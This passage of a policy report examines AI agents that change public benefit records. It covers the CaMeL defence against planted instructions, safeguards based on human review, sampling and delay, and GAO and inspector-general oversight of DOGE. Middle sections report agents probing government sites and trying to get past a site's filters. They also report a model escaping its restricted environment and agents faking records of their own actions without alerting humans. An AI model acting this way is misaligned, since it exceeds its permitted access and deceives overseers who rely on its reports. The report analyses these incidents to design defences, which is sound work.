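A different approach accepts that some planted text will get through and limits what it can affect. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. It divides the agent's work between two language models, as *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains. For the driver's change of address, it would work roughly like this:

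1. The clerk asks for the address on the driver's claim to be updated from her letter.
2. A planning model, which sees the clerk's request but never the letter, writes a short program. It fetches the letter, extracts an address and enters the address on her claim.
3. A second model, which has no access to any tools, reads the letter and returns only the address.
4. A separate program runs the steps. It keeps track of where each piece of data came from and checks the office's rules before each action.

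A planted request in the letter to change the driver's bank account may completely fool the second model, but the plan has no step that changes a bank account, and the second model can't add one. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo.

This protection doesn't depend on recognizing the attack, so it should hold up better than a filter against an attacker who keeps rewording it. But it can't verify that an address is correct. If a forged letter gave a thief's address, CaMeL would enter it, even without a hidden instruction in the letter. CaMeL would also enter a wrong address if the second model misread a letter.

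The design also makes agents less flexible. The driver might mention in her letter that her husband has died, and a good clerk would then check whether she is owed a survivor's benefit. A plan written before anyone opened the letter has no step for that. The office could require the second model to mark any letter that seems to raise another matter, and could send those letters to a clerk. The design is poorly suited to work in which each step depends on the previous document, such as a fraud investigation.

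The two papers describe the reduction in completed tasks a little differently. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* calls performance on AgentDojo "comparable" to that of an unprotected agent, while *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes a "comparatively modest" loss and expects it to shrink as models get better at planning. The loss would probably be small for a pension office that processes the same few kinds of request all year, because people could write and check most of the plans in advance.

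### OpenAI's agents on government websites

Agents can also cross limits when nobody has planted instructions for them. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used several government websites in unexpected ways. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026), they had retrieved public information from two Securities and Exchange Commission sites and public data from the Census Bureau. OpenAI found no sign that the agents had used the commission's login details or changed its data.

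The more worrying episode was an attempted break-in at the Education Department by agents apparently belonging to OpenAI, reported by the research lab Transluce. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs it from public web archives. On June 17, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a department site that publishes civil rights statistics about schools, including a crude attempt to get past the site's normal filters. The attempt failed, and the department found no effect on its website or databases.

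The agents' requests closely match a question about school counselors and race-related bullying in four states, taken from a published test of web research. The agents were apparently being graded on finding an answer and do not seem to have been told to hack, but at least one tried to force more data out of the database than it made available. Cable and colleagues had no record of the agents' reasoning, so they couldn't establish why. They also found aggressive probing of sites belonging to the White House, the Justice Department and several states, though they could not clearly attribute some of this probing to OpenAI. In the records they examined, they found no case of an agent obtaining non-public data.

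In July, OpenAI described a similar tendency in a model it had trained to work for long periods without giving up. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in the newsletter thezvi, the model's persistence included escaping its restricted environment when that environment got in its way. A system trained to finish tasks may treat a deliberate limit much like any other obstacle.

These agents were in training or under test, and a finished product may behave better. Even so, the episode is a strong argument against relying on an agent to respect a limit just because it has been told to. The Education Department was protected because its website rejected the request. If the pension office's agent tried to confirm the driver's move and couldn't open the tax agency's file, it might look for another way in. The tax agency's access controls and the short life of the agent's token should determine whether it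 succeeds, rather than the agent's willingness to follow instructions.

The agents also used a web archive to fetch government pages, then read the copies. A list of permitted destinations would not prevent this if it included the archive. Their requests could also leak information by accident. Fortune (2026) reported that agents had written queries about FBI crime data, along with one user's access key, into a university's public visitor log. Anyone who copied that key could have used whatever service it opened.

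### What a reviewer can catch

OMB requires suitable human oversight for high-impact AI, and most agencies describe it as a person "in the loop". The protection this gives depends on how many wrong changes that person notices. Nobody appears to have published that figure for officials approving an AI agent's changes to benefit records. The Veterans Affairs reviews show how little time an agency may allow, but not how many mistakes the reviewers missed. People tend to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it properly, which psychologists call automation bias, and a tired reviewer with a long queue seems likely to do the same.

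If an agent proposes 5,000 changes a day and each takes two minutes to check, the office needs about 167 hours of review a day. That would take 21 people reviewing for eight hours without a break, or 28 if they can check carefully for only six hours a day.

With 21 reviewers, each sees about 238 changes a day. If 0.5 percent are wrong, a reviewer will see about one error a day, and on some days none. After a week of approving nearly everything, she can reasonably expect the next change to be fine. If the reviewers together catch 80 percent of the errors, five wrong changes a day still get through, and if they catch 40 percent, 15 do. Both rates are guesses, but the office could measure the real rate by mixing known errors into the queue and counting how many the reviewers stop.

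Cutbacks can also make human approval impractical. Rudolf Rojas, the Agriculture Department IT official who called a human in the loop "untenable" in October 2026, said his agency no longer had the staff and contract support for it. Will reported that Rojas wanted agents to have "minimal privileges, minimal role", and would run them without a person only where the agency had analyzed and properly separated its networks and kept monitoring them. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection who spoke at the same event still favored keeping people involved.

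Rojas is probably right that no agency can have someone check every step a busy agent takes. But most of the 167 hours would go on changes that are easy to correct, so an agency could drop approval for those and keep it for the rest.

What the reviewer sees matters as much as how long she has. If the screen shows only the agent's summary and an approval button, planted text that fooled the agent may fool her too, because the agent wrote the summary. She needs to see the original letter, the old entry and the proposed change together. Even that is not enough to catch a forged letter, so she would also have to phone the driver on a number already in the file.

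Oversight can also fail after a problem is detected. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wrote to OpenAI that its security systems had flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and again on July 5, and that the evaluations were allowed to continue both times. According to Casar's office, agents also faked records of their own actions, and none alerted a human. An alert helps only if the person who receives it has the authority to stop the agent and is expected to use that authority.

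### When to approve, sample or delay

An agency can put its reviewers' time where it prevents the most harm. Suppose 400 of the 5,000 daily changes affect a bank account or record a death, and the other 4,600 are new addresses, phone numbers and similar details. The times below again assume two minutes per check.

| Arrangement | Review time per day | Works best when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
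| A person approves every change | 167 hours | There are few changes and each is serious | Reviewers stop looking closely |
| A person approves only large or irreversible changes | 13 hours | The office can say in advance which changes those are | Harm from many small changes |
| A person checks 5 percent afterward | 8 hours | Errors are frequent and easy to correct | Misses most rare errors |
| Changes wait before taking effect | Depends on how many people object | Harm comes later, and someone affected can object in time | Useless against disclosure |

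Requiring a person to approve each change makes sense for a small office, or for the first few weeks of a new agent, when the office is still learning what mistakes the agent makes. As volume grows, the office should acknowledge that nobody reads every change. An "approve all" button lets the agency record who approved the changes, but it doesn't protect the drivers whose records are changed.

Limiting approval to the 400 serious changes gives reviewers enough time to check each one properly. At ten minutes each, including a call to the pensioner where something looks odd, the reviews would take about 67 hours, or roughly a day's work for eight people. Software outside the agent has to decide which changes need approval, because an agent that misunderstands a change may also misjudge how serious it is. The rule should cover totals as well as single items, because a limit of $10,000 per payment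 would not catch 50 payments of $9,000.

An action's size doesn't determine whether it can be reversed. A wrong date of death in a driver's record is one small entry, but her bank may have closed her account by the time someone corrects it. Sending a file outside the agency is also irreversible, whatever the file's size.

Sampling is good at detecting a fault that affects many records. If an update made the agent get 10 percent of addresses wrong, a random 250 out of 5,000 changes would include about 25 errors, and the reviewer would notice quickly. Sampling is nearly useless against a single theft, which has a 95 percent chance of being left out of the sample. The office could check more of the changes that look unusual, but it should keep part of the sample random so that it also finds problems it didn't anticipate.

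Delay suits bank account changes particularly well. If the pension goes out on the 25th and someone changes the account on the 3rd, no money is at risk for three weeks. The office can use the time to tell the driver about the change and ask her to object if she didn't request it. It must use the contact details it held before the change, since a thief will have supplied his own phone number with the new account. If a change arrives on the 24th, a quick call from a clerk would be better than paying the old account, which she may have closed, or paying late.

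A delay protects the people affected only if they hear of the change and the office can reverse it. The database therefore has to keep the old entry where the agent can't delete it, and someone other than the agent has to be able to restore it. For address changes, these safeguards may be enough without prior approval. The agent could make the change at once, the office could write to both addresses, and a clerk would step in only if the driver replied that she hadn't moved.

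## Inspectors, auditors and whistleblowers

A pension office can promise that people will check its 400 serious changes a day, then quietly stop checking when staff leave. Its officials have little reason to announce this, so the bus driver also depends on people outside the chain of command who can ask for evidence. In the DOGE cases, these were auditors, inspectors general, members of Congress and employees who reported what they had seen. They learned a lot about people's access, though often late and with large gaps. None of GAO's published reviews of DOGE access tested an AI agent.

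### What each can demand

| Who | What they can demand | If someone refuses |
|---|---|---|
| GAO | Records and information from federal agencies; some outsiders' records, by subpoena | Formal demand, report to the President and Congress, then a lawsuit |
| Inspector general | Records of the agency the office oversees; outsiders' documents, by subpoena | Report to the agency head and Congress; a court can enforce a subpoena |
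| Congressional committee | Documents and sworn testimony from officials and private individuals | Contempt vote, then prosecution or a lawsuit |
| Whistleblower | Nothing, but can tell the others where to look | Does not apply |

Most inspectors general can't compel testimony from someone who has left the government. This seriously limits investigations involving DOGE staff, many of whom stayed only a few months.

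In practice, a committee's majority controls its subpoena power. The ranking member, who leads the minority party on the committee, can usually only request information. In July 2026, Senate ranking members Warren and Wyden (2026) sent the Treasury Secretary seven sets of questions about DOGE's access and gave him two weeks to reply, but they could not force him to answer. Their letter also says a DOGE employee had improper access for over a year, although the employee had resigned in February 2025.

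### How GAO can take an agency to court

GAO's right to see agency records comes from section 716 of title 31, the U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records*. If an agency doesn't produce a record within a reasonable time, the procedure is as follows:

1. The Comptroller General, who heads GAO, writes to the agency head, stating the legal authority and the reason for the request.
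2. The agency head has 20 days to describe what the agency is withholding and why.
3. If GAO still can't inspect the record, the Comptroller General may report this to the President, the OMB director, the Attorney General, the agency head and Congress.
4. After another 20 days, the Comptroller General may sue in the federal district court in Washington. A judge can punish disobedience of a court order as contempt.

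GAO could sue about 40 days after formally demanding a record. But the President or the OMB director can block the lawsuit by certifying both that the record falls under the public-records exemptions for internal deliberations or law enforcement and that disclosure could substantially impair the government's operations. The current OMB director, Russell Vought, has questioned whether GAO should exist, according to the Daily Herald's *Agencies won't hand over records for an investigation*, which carries Washington Post reporting.

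GAO has reason to be careful about suing for records. In July 2001 it formally demanded records of an energy policy group led by Vice President Dick Cheney (GAO 2019). A judge dismissed its later lawsuit in December 2002 because the Comptroller General lacked standing. Congress strengthened the law in 2017 by stating expressly that the Comptroller General may sue for records. GAO does not appear to have sued any agency over DOGE.

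### The review of six agencies

From March 2025 to September 2026, GAO examined which systems DOGE teams could open at six agencies and whether the agencies had enforced their own security rules. Four agencies reported that the teams had access to more than 23 systems used to manage contracts, grants, staff and finances. GAO could not determine whether team members could view personal data or change anything.

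| Agency | Answers on system access | Answers on security rules |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | Eight systems, with various levels of access | Six people had a privacy briefing and four completed security training; no proof of training for the rest |
| Education Department | Two of six team members had access; level not stated | Five of the six signed the rules of behavior |
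| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Partial | Two people took awareness training; one background check under way, another from 2017 with no confirmed result |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) | Partial | None |
| Small Business Administration | None | None |
| Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) | None | None |

The VA clearly had something to report, because its secretary had said in February 2025 that DOGE representatives were reviewing its contracts. GAO rightly didn't treat silence as evidence of misuse. It concluded that Congress and the public lacked assurance that the six agencies had put the necessary controls in place.

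### The agencies' reasons and GAO's reply

NOAA's general counsel argued that GAO lacked the authority to conduct an audit at the request of a committee's ranking member, according to *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (Bracken, 2026). The text of Section 717 gives this argument some support, because it requires GAO to evaluate a program when either house orders it or a committee with jurisdiction requests it, but doesn't mention ranking members.

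However, section 717 also directs the Comptroller General to evaluate programs on his or her own initiative. GAO is entitled to the records it needs for its duties, regardless of who suggested the audit. GAO replied that it had "ample statutory authority", and it has the better argument. Republicans chaired every committee at the time, so under NOAA's reading the President's own party could have stopped GAO from acting on any request to examine his administration.

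The CFPB, the Education Department and the SEC cited pending lawsuits or the nature of the information. An agency being sued has reason for caution, because a document it gives to GAO could reach its opponents or appear to contradict what it has told a judge. The Department of Health and Human Services raised the second concern in a separate GAO review. According to the Daily Herald, the department supplied many documents but had not provided screenshots or a walk-through meeting to help confirm what DOGE could access. The department said it had been responsive and would continue to work with GAO.

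GAO answered that such concerns don't reduce its right to the records, and that it had routinely obtained similar information from these agencies before. The law requires GAO to keep a record as confidential as the agency must, and its staff face the same penalties for leaks. The Privacy Act also has a specific exception for disclosures to GAO. The agencies' one remaining valid concern is that a sensitive record might not stay private, because section 716 doesn't authorize GAO to withhold information from Congress. That could justify showing auditors a record on site instead of sending a copy, but not refusing to show it. The fear that GAO might receive something different from what a court received is an especially poor reason to refuse, since an auditor ought to find out about such differences.

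The CFPB also complained of an undue burden and said GAO's requests showed "a fundamental lack of understanding of federal executive personnel management".

These refusals were part of a wider pattern. At a staff meeting in May 2026, GAO officials named OMB, the Commerce Department and three other agencies as particularly uncooperative, according to NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* (2026). GAO's general counsel said the agency was still getting what it needed for most of its work. Delays predate this administration. In 2024, GAO complained that President Biden's Education Department regularly held up information.

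GAO has even less leverage over people who have left government. It wrote to Elon Musk at Tesla's headquarters and to an adviser at the company's Washington office. NOTUS's *Congress' Watchdog Is Still Struggling to Get Answers on DOGE* reports that someone signed for both letters but nobody replied.

### The removal of inspectors general

An inspector general works within an agency but reports to Congress as well as to the agency head. This position can give the office better access than GAO has. The VA's inspector general published findings on the contract cancellations in September 2026, the same month GAO reported that the VA had not answered its questions about DOGE. But inspectors general also meet resistance. The Federal Reserve OIG (2026), which oversees the CFPB, could not interview the bureau's leaders for a review of the bureau's staff and contract cuts. It recorded this as a limitation,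 though the leaders responded in writing to a draft.

On January 24, 2025, four days after taking office, Trump fired about 17 inspectors general, including those at the VA, the Education Department and the Small Business Administration. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, and he gave neither. Eight of them sued. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes in Washington ruled that the firings were unlawful, but she refused to reinstate the officials because Trump could give proper notice and remove them again 30 days later.

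The effect on the offices' capacity is harder to measure. Most of their career auditors stayed, and deputies ran the offices until replacements arrived. The new VA inspector general, Cheryl Mason, had been an adviser to the department's secretary, but the office still produced its critical report on the contracts. A bigger practical problem came in October 2025, when OMB withheld money from the council that coordinates inspectors general. Several offices' websites went offline, including pages for reporting wrongdoing.

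The firings may also have made some inspectors general more cautious about what they investigate. This would be hard to detect because there are no reports from audits that were never started.

### What whistleblowers revealed and what happened to them

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 forbids agencies to punish employees for disclosing what they reasonably, even if mistakenly, believe is a violation of law, gross mismanagement, gross waste, an abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. But the Act generally doesn't protect the public release of information that another law makes secret, so a clerk reporting misuse of a driver's file would be safer taking it to an inspector general or Congress than to a newspaper.

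A whistleblower who suffers retaliation can complain to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates, and the Merit Systems Protection Board can order a remedy such as reinstatement. Trump fired the head of the Office of Special Counsel in February 2025, and the board then lacked enough members to decide cases for several months that year.

Whistleblowers made two of the most serious allegations about DOGE. Daniel Berulis's concerned access at the labor board, and Charles Borges's concerned the copying of the Social Security number file. Both cases remain unsettled, as does the later complaint about Social Security data on a thumb drive. On this record, whistleblowers are good at showing investigators where to look, but their accounts can't replace an investigation.

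People who spoke up appear to have suffered for it. Borges resigned within days of his complaint and said the agency's treatment of him had left him no choice. Berulis's lawyer said that before Berulis went to Congress, someone taped a threatening note to his door with photographs of him walking in his neighborhood. Nobody has publicly established who left it. David Lebryk, the senior Treasury official who resisted early requests for payment data, was not a whistleblower but lost his job. He was "pushed out" after refusing to provide access, according to Government Executive (2026).

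AI agents could make this kind of detection rarer. Berulis noticed unusual traffic because monitoring systems was part of his job, and Borges heard about the copied file from colleagues. If an agent reads 40,000 claims overnight, there may be no colleague to notice. The engineers who maintain the agent could still report a problem, but they may work for the vendor and fall under different whistleblower laws.

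### From the event to a public finding

The mistaken write access at the Treasury began on January 31, 2025. Warren and Wyden asked GAO to review DOGE's access on February 4, and GAO accepted eight days later. It published its findings on April 28, 2026, almost 15 months after the write access began.

| Event | First detailed public account | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| Labor board, March 2025 | Whistleblower, April 2025 | 1 month |
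| Copying of the Social Security number file, approved June 2025 | Whistleblower, August 2025 | 2 months |
| Social Security data shared through Cloudflare, March 2025 | Government's correction in court, January 2026 | 10 months |
| Write access at the Treasury, January 2025 | Treasury's sworn statements in court, February 2025 | Weeks |
| The same write access | GAO audit, April 2026 | 15 months |
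| Rushed contract reviews at the VA, February 2025 | Inspector general's report, September 2026 | 19 months |

The last row is a little unfair to journalists, who had reported on parts of the VA's review much earlier. Still, whistleblowers generally came forward quickly with claims that were hard to verify, while auditors took longer and had better evidence. The New York lawsuit produced the best combination of speed and reliability, despite the disagreement over dates.

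Audits take time partly because GAO has to test evidence and let the agency comment, which makes its findings harder to dismiss. When agencies refuse GAO's requests, they add delay without improving the audit. GAO's leaders told staff in May to consider narrowing their requests to reluctant agencies, according to NOTUS. Compromise may produce more records than a lawsuit would, but after 18 months of unanswered questions, a formal demand seems overdue.

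In 15 months, the vendor may have replaced the AI agent's model several times, so the auditors' findings could describe a version that nobody uses any longer. The security logs may also be gone, since agencies have to keep them for only a year. The pension office could avoid losing the agent's logs by saving them as soon as an audit or complaint begins. It could also let GAO and the inspector general read those logs at any time without requesting each one.

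### What the new Congress could change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. They will then chair the committees that request GAO reviews, so agencies will no longer be able to object that a Democratic request came from a ranking member. The objections about lawsuits and sensitive information will remain.

From January, the new majority could also use committee subpoenas to require sworn testimony from Musk, former DOGE staff or an AI vendor. *Investigating Elon* (Moynihan, 2026), a professor's argument for making Musk testify, describes how Republicans blocked an earlier attempt. Democrats had more members in the room, so the acting chair suspended the committee's business until enough Republicans arrived.

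Congressional subpoenas are slow to enforce. If an official defies one, the Justice Department, which answers to the President, decides whether to prosecute for contempt. A lawsuit to enforce the subpoena can outlast the Congress that started it. A House committee subpoenaed Trump's former White House counsel, Don McGahn, in April 2019 and did not interview him until June 2021. Private companies have less legal ground to resist, so a vendor's logs may be easier to get than an agency's. According to Moynihan, Trump has suggested mass pardons for DOGE staff. Pardons would protect them from federal prosecution, but could also make it harder for them to refuse to testify on grounds of self-incrimination.

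Democrats have announced less about government data than about other subjects. Before the election, several House committees were planning to investigate Musk and DOGE, and Democrats on the Ways and Means Committee wanted an inquiry into the alleged theft of Social Security data, according to Raw Story's *Trump's 'original sin' in crosshairs of looming Congressional investigation list* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report. After the election, the officials Democrats promised to subpoena were mainly involved in immigration enforcement, according to Gooding's *Democrats plan avalanche of subpoenas for Trump admin* (2026). Robert Garcia, who is expected to chair the House Oversight Committee, has also promised to renew the investigation of the Jeffrey Epstein case. Any inquiry into DOGE's use of data will compete with these investigations for staff and hearing time.

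The White House is preparing to resist investigations. Its counsel, Will Scharf, told Garcia in a November letter that the administration expected them to stay "within settled constitutional limits" and would not submit to "unlawful process". Garcia replied that Congress did not need the White House's permission (Skinner, 2026, *House Oversight Committee takes stand against Trump*). Some records may instead come out through a watchdog group's lawsuit for public records about DOGE, which the Supreme Court agreed in October to hear (Scripps News, 2026, *Supreme Court agrees to hear watchdog lawsuit seeking records*).

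Congress could get further by attaching conditions to funding. For example, a spending bill could bar an agency from running an AI agent that can change benefit records until GAO has received the agent's logs and a list of its permissions. Trump could veto the bill, but he would also be rejecting money his agencies need. A veto could lead to a government shutdown, which would disrupt some of the services the condition was meant to protect.

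A separate law would be easier for the president to veto, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. If Congress did enact one, two small amendments would address problems from the DOGE reviews. One would add ranking members to the list of people who can request a GAO evaluation, and the other would stop the OMB director from blocking a lawsuit over OMB's own records.
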